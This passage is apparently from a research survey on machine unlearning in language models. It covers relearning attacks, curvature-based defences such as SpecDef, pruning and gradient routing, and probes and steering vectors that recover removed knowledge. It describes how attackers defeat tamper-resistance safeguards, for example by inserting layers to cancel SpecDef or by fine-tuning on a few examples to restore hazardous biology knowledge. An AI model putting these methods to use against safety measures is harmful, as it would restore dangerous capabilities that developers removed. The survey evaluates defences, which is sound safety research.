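For a model with two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and $\rho = 0.01$, the attack would change the weights by (0.006, 0.008). As in TAR, the method calculates a gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. This moves the model to a region where the forget loss is flat, so small weight changes in any direction barely affect it.

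Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO and used the combination to make Zephyr unlearn biology. They also tried random weight changes in place of the worst-case change that SAM uses. The table shows the biology score after training on a few forget examples.

| Method | No attack | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
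| NPO with random changes | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |

SAM lowered the general-knowledge score only slightly, from 44% to 42%. It helped most when the attacker made repeated passes over the same 20 examples and least with 60 examples, when the model recovered most of its lost accuracy despite SAM.

SAM's advantage was hard to detect when Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate. At 0.00001, NPO with SAM took 43 steps to reverse and plain NPO took 40. At half that rate, the counts were 73 and 66, but runs varied by about 11 steps. This may be because an attacker can compensate for a flatter loss by taking larger steps. Rosati and colleagues similarly argue from theory that flattening the loss alone is unlikely to work, because it lets the attacker use a higher learning rate. They think a defender should make the loss more sharply curved instead.

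### How curvature and distance affect the number of steps

The theory relates the length of an attack to two quantities. One is $L$, the greatest curvature of the attacker's loss, which measures how abruptly its slope can change. The other is the distance from the released weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta_*$ that solve the attacker's task. Rosati and colleagues take two standard results from optimisation theory, one for plain gradient descent and one for a faster variant due to Yurii Nesterov. The number of steps $k$ is sufficient if, respectively,

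$$k \ge \frac{\left(L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert\right)^2}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

In the first formula, $\epsilon$ is the slope at which the attack counts as finished, and in the second it is the remaining excess loss. Doubling the distance quadruples the number of steps in the first formula and roughly doubles it in the second. Doubling the curvature quadruples the first and multiplies the second by about 1.4. Both formulas give upper bounds, so a particular attack may need far fewer steps. The second formula also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, but a language model's loss has that shape only near a solution, if at all.

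Curvature matters because it limits the learning rate. Take a model with one weight $w$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}Lw^2$, where $L$ is the curvature and the loss is lowest at $w=0$. The slope is $Lw$, so a gradient descent step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta L$. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and the attack succeeds once the weight is within 0.01 of zero.

| Curvature | Learning rate | Each step multiplies the weight by | Steps needed |
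|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −1.2 | Never succeeds |
| 200 | 0.1 | −19 | Never succeeds |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |

For curvature $L$, the best learning rate is $1/L$, and any rate above $2/L$ makes the weight swing further from the solution at every step. Raising the curvature from 2 to 200 therefore stops an attacker who keeps the old learning rate, but an attacker who lowers the rate to 0.005 still succeeds in one step.

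High curvature in one weight slows the attack when the model has a second weight with lower curvature. Suppose the first weight has a curvature of 200 and the second has a curvature of 2. Both share a learning rate, which the first weight limits to about 0.005. At that rate, each step multiplies the second weight by 0.99, so the attack needs 459 steps to bring it within 0.01 of zero. If both curvatures were 2, the attack would need only one step from the same starting point.

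A defence could slow relearning in the same way without removing any knowledge, so a high step count alone is poor evidence that a method has erased anything.

Rosati and colleagues consider two other ways to slow an attack. A defender could try to leave the model in a dip in the loss that training can't escape, but such dips are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The defender could also increase the distance to the solution. They think this has little potential because pretrained weights already lie close to solutions for most tasks, and they report that gradient ascent methods meant to do this have not worked well.

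### Does TAR raise the curvature?

TAR's results at different learning rates look more like an effect of distance than of curvature. The attacks used AdamW, an optimizer that changes the weights at each step by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far the attack had to move the weights. Undoing TAR took 126, 76 and 66 steps at rates of 5, 8 and 10 millionths, so the products are 630, 608 and 660. These are nearly constant, as we would expect if the required distance were fixed. For RMU, the products are 200, 264 and 300, so undoing TAR meant moving the weights two to three times as far. Some of that movement may have repaired general damage.

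At the highest learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, the model unlearned with TAR still recovered the knowledge in about 66 steps, and none of the runs diverged. This suggests that high curvature was not the main obstacle, because it should have made such fast training fail. The higher rate did not speed up recovery any further, which could mean that curvature had begun to limit the attack. But recovery from NPO levelled off at the same point, so this probably has little to do with TAR in particular.

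The exploding gradients that Qi and colleagues saw suggest a steep region only around the released weights. The formulas use the greatest curvature anywhere, so they exaggerate the effect of a small steep region. An attacker can take a few small steps at the start and then train at normal speed.

### SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues built SpecDef (Spectral Deformation) to test their theory. It raises the curvature while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged, which is possible because different weights can define the same function.

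Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 1. SpecDef could change these weights to 3,000 and 0.001 without changing the model's output, because their product would still be 3. If the input is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the output is currently correct, the greatest curvature of the loss is the sum of the squared weights. This sum rises from 10 to about 9 million, so the best learning rate for further training falls from 0.1 to about 0.0000001.

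In a real model, the weights form matrices, and a matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that large singular values can force the curvature of the loss to be high. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a chosen factor, then inserts an extra layer after each matrix to cancel the effect. This involves no training and takes less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion parameters.

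They applied it to five layers of a Llama model that had already undergone unlearning with ELM. With a factor of 10,000, every attack at every learning rate tested made the model diverge within about ten steps, and the biology score stayed below 25%. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with a factor of a billion. Optimizers designed for high curvature also failed once the factor was large enough.

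The factor has to be large. With a factor of 1,000, the defence failed on the 20-billion-parameter model. In a separate test on harmful requests, the same factor helped the attacker at the lowest learning rate, cutting the average number of steps from 293 to 33. The gradients had grown, but most runs hadn't become unstable.

SpecDef also blocks every kind of training, including harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people download open-weight models. Rosati and colleagues hope that future versions could raise the curvature only for harmful data, but they have not shown how.

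### Why an informed attacker can cancel the slowdown

An attacker who knows about the defence can also rewrite the weights without changing the function. Rosati and colleagues prove that if the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers is $M$, then inserting at most $(k-1)n$ extra layers is enough to reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

The attacker replaces one matrix that stretches vectors a lot with a chain of $k$ matrices that each stretch them much less. If $M$ is 1,000,000 and $k$ is 3, each matrix in the chain needs a largest singular value of only 100, and the attacker adds two layers for every original one. The number of added layers grows linearly with the number of original layers but much more slowly with the strength of the defence, because squaring $M$ only doubles the $k$ needed to keep each matrix's largest singular value the same.

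Their measurements are consistent with this. When SpecDef had altered a single layer by a factor of 100,000, adding one layer was enough to bring the biology score back above 60% in 130 steps. A factor of a million required two added layers, and a factor of a billion required three.

Undoing SpecDef took more memory and time when it had altered every layer. In a model with 360 million parameters, cancelling a factor of 100,000 made the model about four times larger, and cancelling a factor of 10 million made it about ten times larger. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Many people with a good graphics card could still run this.

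A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. Under assumptions that fit most current networks, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and longer chains can cancel any such change. Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing down training can't provide security against a well-informed attacker. The theorems don't apply in the same way to a method that removes information, because rewriting the matrices leaves the model's function unchanged and can't supply missing facts. The rewriting could still change how fast the model relearns those facts.

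### Is friction still worth having?

The developers of these defences mostly accept that a determined attacker will defeat them. Tamirisa and colleagues say that tamper resistance makes an attack take more resources at first, but that attackers can eventually get around it. Rosati and colleagues distinguish security, which has to hold against an adversary, from safety in settings where nobody is trying to break the model. They consider a defence useful if it makes ordinary fine-tuning less likely to remove a model's safeguards by accident, even if an expert could defeat it. Such a defence might also deter people with little skill or money.

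Qi and colleagues are more sceptical about the existing methods, but they agree that limited protection can be worthwhile if developers state its limits. They compare it to the rating of a safe, which may certify that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

Some evidence suggests that training against simulated attacks helps against weak attacks. *TamperBench* tested an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful, which is closer to an accident than to a serious attempt. With its settings tuned for this attack, TAR reduced harmfulness on one Llama model from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 whatever the settings.

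The case for deterring unskilled attackers is weaker. Once one skilled person has restored the knowledge, they can publish the altered weights, and nobody who downloads them has to repeat the work. But innocent users face the added difficulty every time they fine-tune the protected model.

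## Does deleting weights delete the knowledge?

Deleting weights deletes knowledge only if the knowledge was stored in those weights and nowhere else in the model. In an ordinary language model, knowledge is usually spread out, so pruning (setting chosen weights to zero) tends to slow relearning without stopping it, and it can greatly reduce the model's general ability. Deletion has worked better in small models whose developers confined the knowledge to a few weights from the start of pretraining.

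### How researchers choose what to delete

A neuron in a feed-forward block is one of the block's learned patterns together with its value vector. Its activation is the coefficient that scales the vector. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced Selective Pruning, which compares how active each neuron is on the two datasets:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n) + \epsilon}$$

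Here $I$ is usually the neuron's average absolute activation on the forget set $D_f$ or the retain set $D_r$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on forget data and 0.1 on retain data scores about 6, and one that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1. Selective Pruning deletes the first neuron and keeps the second, even though the second is more active. It deletes a neuron by setting the neuron's input weights, bias and output weights to zero.

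Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each round, because another part of a model sometimes takes over the function of a deleted one. When they removed programming ability from OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy at predicting code fell by about 35% while accuracy on other text fell by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on other text fell by 20%. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder. Neurons therefore specialise to some degree, but many contribute to both the forgotten ability and the retained ones.

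Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026, selects individual weights instead of whole neurons. The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input channel $j$ of a layer to output $i$. FRP measures the typical size of the channel's activation on forget data, $x_j^f$, and on retain data, $x_j^r$, and gives the weight two importance values:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}$$

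For example, a weight of 0.4 on a channel with activations of 6 on forget data and 2 on retain data has a forget importance of 1.2 and a retain importance of 0.13. FRP then ranks the weights that feed each output and combines the ranks:

$$S_{ij} = \text{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\text{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\text{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for deleting weights that matter for retain data, and $\lambda$ favours large weights, because removing them has more effect. In most experiments, FRP deleted the top-scoring 3% of feed-forward weights.

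Using ranks turned out to be essential. When Chen and colleagues instead multiplied each weight's size by its forget-to-retain ratio and deleted the top 3%, the model's utility fell to zero. The largest weights dominated that score, and the model's other abilities also depended on them.

### Why a deleted weight can stay dead

In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of the input channels. The gradient for a weight is the gradient at the output multiplied by the activation of the weight's input channel:

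$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\,x_j$$

If a channel's activation is zero on every training example, the weight's gradient is zero too, so training can't change the weight. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why training on retain data may fail to undo pruning.

Suppose a layer has two input channels, one output, and original weights of 2 and 3. Retain data have inputs of (1, 0), which activate only the first channel, so the correct output is 2. Forget data have inputs of (1, 1), which activate both channels, so the correct output is 5. One developer unlearns by deleting the second weight, while another does so by lowering the first weight from 2 to −1.

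| | Deleted weight | Lowered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after unlearning | 2 and 0 | −1 and 3 |
| Output on forget data | 2 | 2 |
| Weights after training on retain data | 2 and 0 | 2 and 3 |
| Output on forget data after that training | 2 | 5 |

At first, both models appear to have forgotten the answer equally well. Training on retain data repairs the lowered weight and brings back the answer, but it leaves the deleted weight at zero because the second channel never activates.

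The protection weakens once the attacker has forget data, which activate the second channel. Training the pruned model on forget data alone raises both weights by 1.5, to 3.5 and 1.5. The output on forget data is then correct, but the output on retain data is 3.5 instead of 2. Training on both kinds of data restores the original weights, 2 and 3.

In real models, few channels are completely inactive on retain data, and even weak activation may be enough to restore a deleted weight. AdamW, the optimizer in most of these attacks, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A channel that activates weakly but consistently could therefore regain its weight almost as fast as a strongly active one.

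The argument also doesn't cover the rest of the model. A neuron whose input weights, bias and output weights are all zero receives no gradient from any data, even forget data, because each gradient contains a factor that is zero. Ordinary training therefore cannot revive it, so if a model recovers after losing such a neuron, the recovery must come from other weights.

### What the relearning attacks recovered

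Chen and colleagues ran their three attacks (forget data, retain data and a mixture of both) on models that had unlearned TOFU's invented authors. The table gives utility before the attacks and extraction strength afterwards, averaged over the attacks and three sizes of forget set. The milder version of FRP makes a smaller overall change to the weights.

| Method | Utility, 1B | Extraction after attack, 1B | Utility, 3B | Extraction after attack, 3B |
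|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.596 | 0.072 | 0.658 | 0.080 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.664 | 0.339 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.188 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.486 | 0.203 | 0.589 | 0.391 |
| FRP | 0.384 | 0.085 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| FRP, milder | 0.494 | 0.157 | 0.555 | 0.151 |

On the one-billion-parameter Llama model, FRP came close to the oracle after the attacks, but its utility was about a third lower, so some of its apparent resistance may come from general damage to the model. The milder version is a fairer comparison because it had about the same utility as NPO and Selective Pruning, and it still ended with lower extraction strength than either.

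At three billion parameters, Selective Pruning did worse than NPO on every measure in the table. It had removed less before the attacks, and its extraction strength rose more during them, by 0.204 compared with 0.106 for NPO. Deleting neurons therefore doesn't by itself make a model resistant. FRP still had the lowest extraction strength, but even its milder version lost 0.10 of utility, while NPO lost none.

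The case for FRP over NPO is weaker than these averages suggest. In another experiment on the smaller model, Chen and colleagues used a different NPO model, with a utility of 0.568 against 0.405 for FRP. One pass over the mixture of forget and retain data raised extraction strength by about the same amount for both, from 0.085 to 0.137 for NPO and from 0.062 to 0.120 for FRP. They also compared FRP with RMU at equal utility. FRP recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less, but RMU is unusually easy to reverse.

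Longer attacks reversed most of the forgetting under every method. After ten passes, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP, while the oracle reached 0.365 with the same training. Some of FRP's increase must be new learning, since the oracle also learned some of the text. But the pruned model scored about twice as high as the oracle, which suggests that pruning left behind something that made the text easier to relearn.

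WMDP may be a harder test than TOFU because its questions cover knowledge from pretraining. FRP lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the cyber questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and its MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%. Training on retain data then left the FRP model's cyber accuracy at 41.7%, but raised the RMU model's from 47.9% to 55.2%. The gradient argument predicts this for an attacker without forget data. However, the FRP model's 42.9% was far above guessing, so much of the knowledge was still available before any attack.

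*Roots Beneath the Cut* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the zeros left by deleting weights in image generators can also reveal something about what a developer removed.

### Pruned concepts can reappear in other neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tracked where a pruned concept reappears when a model relearns it. They fine-tuned three small models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task.

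After pruning, DistilBERT's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of names the model finds, and 1 is perfect. After retraining for two passes over the training data, the score recovered to 0.915. The concept had also moved. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons strongly associated with place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier.

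Neurons that took over the concept after retraining had often responded to something similar before. One had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and later also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". If this is typical, removing a concept's main neurons leaves related neurons that can learn it quickly. The link between a neuron's old and new roles varied a lot, so Lo and colleagues don't treat it as established.

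Their experiment supports the conclusion that a network can lose half of its neurons and still have enough capacity to learn the concept again elsewhere. It doesn't show that the deleted knowledge survived, because the retraining data contained labelled place names, so the models could have learned the task afresh, and no held-out relearning test separated the two possibilities. The ranking also didn't always find the most important neurons. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, deleting the top-ranked half lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number at random lowered it to 0.219.

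### Does finding the right layers help?

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changes to a model last longer when they target the place where it looks up a fact. The experiments used three models of seven to nine billion parameters and facts about which sport an athlete plays. Linear probes predicted the sport from the activations more and more accurately between about layers 2 and 8, so the researchers concluded that the feed-forward blocks in those layers add the fact to the residual stream. Later layers then extract it and turn it into an answer.

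Guo and colleagues compared this choice with methods that select the components that most affect the model's output. These tend to be in the later layers, which express the answer. Changing them can block one way of giving the answer while the earlier layers still supply the fact.

In one experiment, researchers trained the models to forget that certain athletes play basketball, changing only the selected parts of each model. In the original question format, the versions below then gave the correct sport less than 1% of the time, except for causal tracing, which gave it 20% of the time. The differences between versions were clearer on multiple-choice questions.

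| Part of the model changed | Correct sport in multiple-choice format |
|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 11.0% |
| All weights | 19.6% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 27.9% |
| Selected by effect on output (attribution patching) | 76.7% |
| Selected by effect on output (causal tracing) | 84.9% |

When the researchers set the same number of weights to zero in each version, instead of retraining them, changes to the fact-lookup layers were again the hardest to undo.

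They also ran a held-out relearning test on models edited to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sports. The models recovered as much as 63% of the held-out facts when causal tracing had selected the components to edit, but only about 20% when the edits were in the fact-lookup layers.

This shows that a poor choice of components makes relearning easier, but not that a precise choice is needed to make it harder. Guo and colleagues report that editing all the weights, or randomly chosen components, made models almost as resistant to relearning as editing the fact-lookup layers did. On a broader set of facts, no version recovered more than 7%, so that test doesn't show which version resists relearning best.

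### Confining knowledge during pretraining

A developer can control where the model stores knowledge during training, instead of searching for it afterward. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking some of the gradients, so that examples from the forget set mainly update a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

This approach may work even when the developer hasn't labelled all the forget data. Once the reserved weights have learned features that help with labelled examples, the same features reduce the model's errors on similar unlabelled examples. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the topic. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

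Gradient routing was tested on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories that mention forests or trees as the forget set. When some of these stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than leaving the labelled ones out of training. When all of them were labelled, leaving them out made the model most resistant to retraining on 64 forget stories. In that case, gradient routing resisted retraining no better than RMU, after correcting for the general damage gradient routing did to the model.

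Cloud and colleagues also trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 words related to virology to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons increased the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text. Some biology-specific removal therefore survived retraining, but most of the initial increase in loss disappeared.

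Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with biology as the forget set. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads (the units that make up attention). Training followed a different rule for each kind of article:

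- Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other articles passed through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the remaining weights learned to work without them.
- The rest trained the whole model normally, including any biology that the labels had missed.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero and fine-tuned the model on equal amounts of biology and other text. They counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally on all the data. An RMU model took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology text. The selectively masked model took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles also took 350 steps, and a model trained on everything except the biology articles took 325.

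General damage explains some of this resistance, because masking also made the model slightly worse at predicting other text. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they stopped early, when they reached the same general loss. In the later part of the attack, the masked model relearned at about the same rate as the filtered model trained without biology articles. Masking has no clear advantage over filtering here, but both took about seven times as long to undo as RMU.

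The researchers also measured how much knowledge ends up in the other weights when labels are missing. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget set and a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. This percentage was lower in larger models, although the largest model in this test was still tiny by current standards.

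Masking requires a developer to plan the removal before pretraining, and it used about 5% more compute for the same general performance. The models were too small to answer WMDP questions, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to one model with several removable modules, which approximates five separate models trained on filtered data.

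### Moving knowledge in a finished model

After training a model, a developer can try to move the knowledge before deleting it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this in mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward layer into many small blocks called experts. A component called the router sends each token to a few experts.

Jin and colleagues' method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model uses more for forget text than for general text. In further training, forget text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while both update the router. REX then removes the new experts and applies RMU to reduce any remaining knowledge.

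The removal and the RMU stage together lowered the WMDP biology score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 83.2% to 32.4%, and its MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Putting the new experts back raised the biology score to 80.8%, so they held much of the knowledge or gave the model a way to use it.

The new experts didn't hold all of the knowledge, though. In another model, Intern-S2, cutting them out lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%, so the new experts did hold some of the knowledge. The later RMU stage then lowered the score to 29.6%, a larger drop than the deletion caused. Jin and colleagues attribute the knowledge that survived the deletion to the original experts and to parts of the network that their training never changed, such as attention.

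They also report that REX keeps its effect through ordinary fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens of instruction data, the Qwen model scored 42.8% on biology, compared with 78.3% for a version unlearned with RMU. But they fine-tuned the REX model with the new experts attached and cut them out afterwards, which also removed anything those experts had learned. An attacker would have to start from the released model, which lacks those experts, so these scores don't show how quickly that model would relearn the biology.

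## What can be recovered without retraining?

Many unlearned models still hold forgotten knowledge that can be recovered without retraining, but the amount recovered depends on the test. A fact is readable if a probe can find it in the model's activations. It is switchable if linear recovery works, meaning that adding or removing a fixed direction makes the model give the answer again. It is retrainable if a short relearning attack restores it faster than a model that never knew the fact would learn it. These properties often occur together, but several experiments have found one without another, so a single test can be misleading.

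### What probes find in image classifiers

Some of the clearest probing results come from image classifiers, because it is practical to retrain them without the forgotten class. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, researchers took a network that sorts small pictures into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset and made it forget airplanes. To probe the network, they kept its internal layers fixed and trained a new linear output layer on all ten classes. They also ran a relearning attack on some of the models with five airplane pictures, counting the training passes until each model recognised at least 90% of the airplanes in a test set.

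| Model | Airplanes recognised by the model | Airplanes recognised by the probe | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | Not applicable |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 44–48, in 7 of 10 models |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | Not tested |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | Never, in 3 runs |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0% | 70.2% | 15–16, in 2 of 3 runs |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 4–5 |

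(SSD is a relative of weight removal that shrinks the weights most important to the forgotten class.)

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, but the probe reached 45% even on the retrained network. That network had no airplanes in its training data, so the probe must have learned the class from features the network had developed for other pictures. Only accuracy above 45% is therefore evidence that knowledge of airplanes survived unlearning. By that standard, SSD and POUR-D kept about half of the original model's advantage over the retrained one, POUR-P kept nearly three quarters, and SCRUB kept almost none.

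*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also found substantial probe accuracy in a model that had never seen the forgotten class. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore scores probe recovery relative to a retrained model.

Probe accuracy did not predict how fast the models relearned. SSD and POUR-D had the same probe accuracy, but POUR-D needed about half as many passes to reach the target. Amnesiac had higher probe accuracy than either and never reached it. SCRUB relearned fastest, although its probe accuracy matched the baseline. But when it reached the target it scored 0% on everything else, so it had probably learned to call almost every picture an airplane, which requires no memory of airplanes.

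### A secret that returns within three steps

A probe can also detect a trace that the model doesn't need in order to give the answer. In the small model from *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, described earlier, a probe could still read the memorised secret perfectly after an edit, and one training step on the secret brought it back. Edits to other weights took two or three steps to reverse.

Neither measurement is very informative, although the secret in this case seems to be both readable by a probe and easy to retrain. Each model held only one secret, so the probe had the easy task of separating a single memorised example from the rest. There is no step count for a model that had never learned the secret, and such a small network might learn a short string almost as fast from scratch. Even the unedited model took two steps by the same count.

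One of the edits also separates the two properties. Setting the embeddings of the secret's tokens (the vectors that represent them at the input) to zero lowered the probe's accuracy to 50%, which is chance, but an edit to the embeddings took only two steps to reverse.

A harder version of the test used nine secrets and required the probe to recognise one it had not been trained on. The probe was still perfect after MEMIT, a method that rewrites the weights holding an association. The researchers also trained the model to imitate a clean teacher, a network that had never memorised the secrets. The model then produced the secrets almost as rarely as the teacher, but the probe scored 92% on it, compared with at most 66% on the teacher.

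To find out whether a model uses what the probe detects, the researchers tested Pythia-70M, a small pretrained model that can recite common software licences. They trained a probe to tell memorised passages from paraphrases and measured how much more accurate it was at this than at telling one set of paraphrases from another. At the layer where the signal was strongest, the difference was 64 percentage points. Removing the probe's direction there cut the difference to 16 points, but the model kept reciting the licences, and the probability of each token fell by at most 11% on average. The model therefore doesn't need that direction to recite memorised text, so a direction that a probe uses to detect a fact may not switch that fact on or off.

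Some of the signal does not come from memory, since the advantage averaged 19 points across the layers even in a network with random weights, compared with 32 in the pretrained model. A probe trained on naturally memorised text also failed to recognise a secret added by fine-tuning, so probe results on invented facts may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

Very low probe accuracy can also be misleading. After Pythia-70M was trained so that a probe could not detect its memorised text, a new probe got every held-out passage wrong. There were only two possible labels, so reversing the new probe's answers would make them all correct. An auditor who took 0% accuracy as proof of removal would have been wrong, because the information was still in the model.

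### When a probe finds nothing

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) evaluated the tests on models whose contents were known. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of 108 invented people, then made them forget the cities of 48. For comparison, Kaleem also trained oracles, models that had never seen those 48 people. Another set of models unlearned the facts with their lower layers frozen, much like Deeb and Roger's earlier control. The frozen layers must still contain the facts, whatever the models answer.

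The results below are for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten person scores higher in the tested model than another randomly chosen forgotten person scores in the oracle. A value of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the two models.

| Test | Lower layers frozen | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
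| Logit lens on the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Held-out relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to activations partway through the network, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. The relearning test trains on half of the forgotten people and scores the other half. (In that row, the range for models with frozen layers also covers GPT-2 Small.)

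All three tests detect the facts in the models with frozen layers, while the models' answers alone barely distinguish them from the oracle (0.52 to 0.55). On RMU, the probe detects no more than it does in the oracle, yet training on half of the facts brings back many of the others. The NPO models show the same pattern more weakly. With only 48 people, 0.58 isn't far from chance, but GPT-2 Small gave 0.61 and 0.69. So a probe that detects nothing doesn't show that a model will relearn slowly.

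Every unlearned model also showed signs of unlearning in its output probabilities. There was no reason for the oracle to give a person's true birth city an especially low probability, but the unlearned models gave it a far lower one. For RMU on Qwen3, it was lower by a factor of about 3,000 on average. This difference reveals that unlearning has taken place, but it doesn't show that anyone can recover the answer.

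The probes may have missed the facts because they were too simple. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of the output layer on each layer's activations, so that the copies could write out whole answers instead of choosing between a few options. They trained the copies on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest. In one example from a set of news articles, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a copy applied a few layers earlier gave the correct year, 2005. The method also recovered a lot of information from RMU models, which had seemed clean when tested with linear probes on multiple-choice questions.

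They also prove that an answer can be fully present in the activations and have no effect on the output. Suppose a model has two activations, $a$ and $b$, and calculates its scores for two possible answers like this:

$$\text{score(Paris)} = a + 5b, \qquad \text{score(Rome)} = 2a + 5b$$

Changing $b$ raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. $b$ could therefore encode the correct answer perfectly without affecting the model's output, while a new output layer could easily read it. As with the airplanes, though, a trained output layer may predict some answers from general patterns in the forget set, so its score is most informative when compared with an oracle's.

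### Steering vectors that restore answers

Linear recovery is a stricter test than probing because the model has to produce the answer through its own later layers. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and made two models forget 1% of its 200 invented authors. They then built a steering vector, a direction to add to or subtract from the activations, without using data about those authors.

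They took the model from before unlearning and made a copy of it forget a different group of authors. The average difference between the two models' activations on questions about that group gave a direction $g$ for each layer. They then subtracted this direction from the activations $h$ of the model that had forgotten the original authors:

$$h' = h - \alpha\lVert h\rVert\, g$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so with $g = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ the new activations are (0.5, 4).

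The direction comes from other authors, so it can't supply the forgotten answers, but it still restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B after unlearning with DPO. Random directions of the same size had a much smaller effect. A direction built from English questions also worked in the other four languages, which suggests it cancels something more general than the suppression of particular English words.

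Gradient ascent and NPO were open to this kind of recovery as well. The table shows the best recovery scores on Gemma2-9B.

| Method | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 56% | 81% | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| NPO | 69% | 63% | 58% | 66% | 51% |

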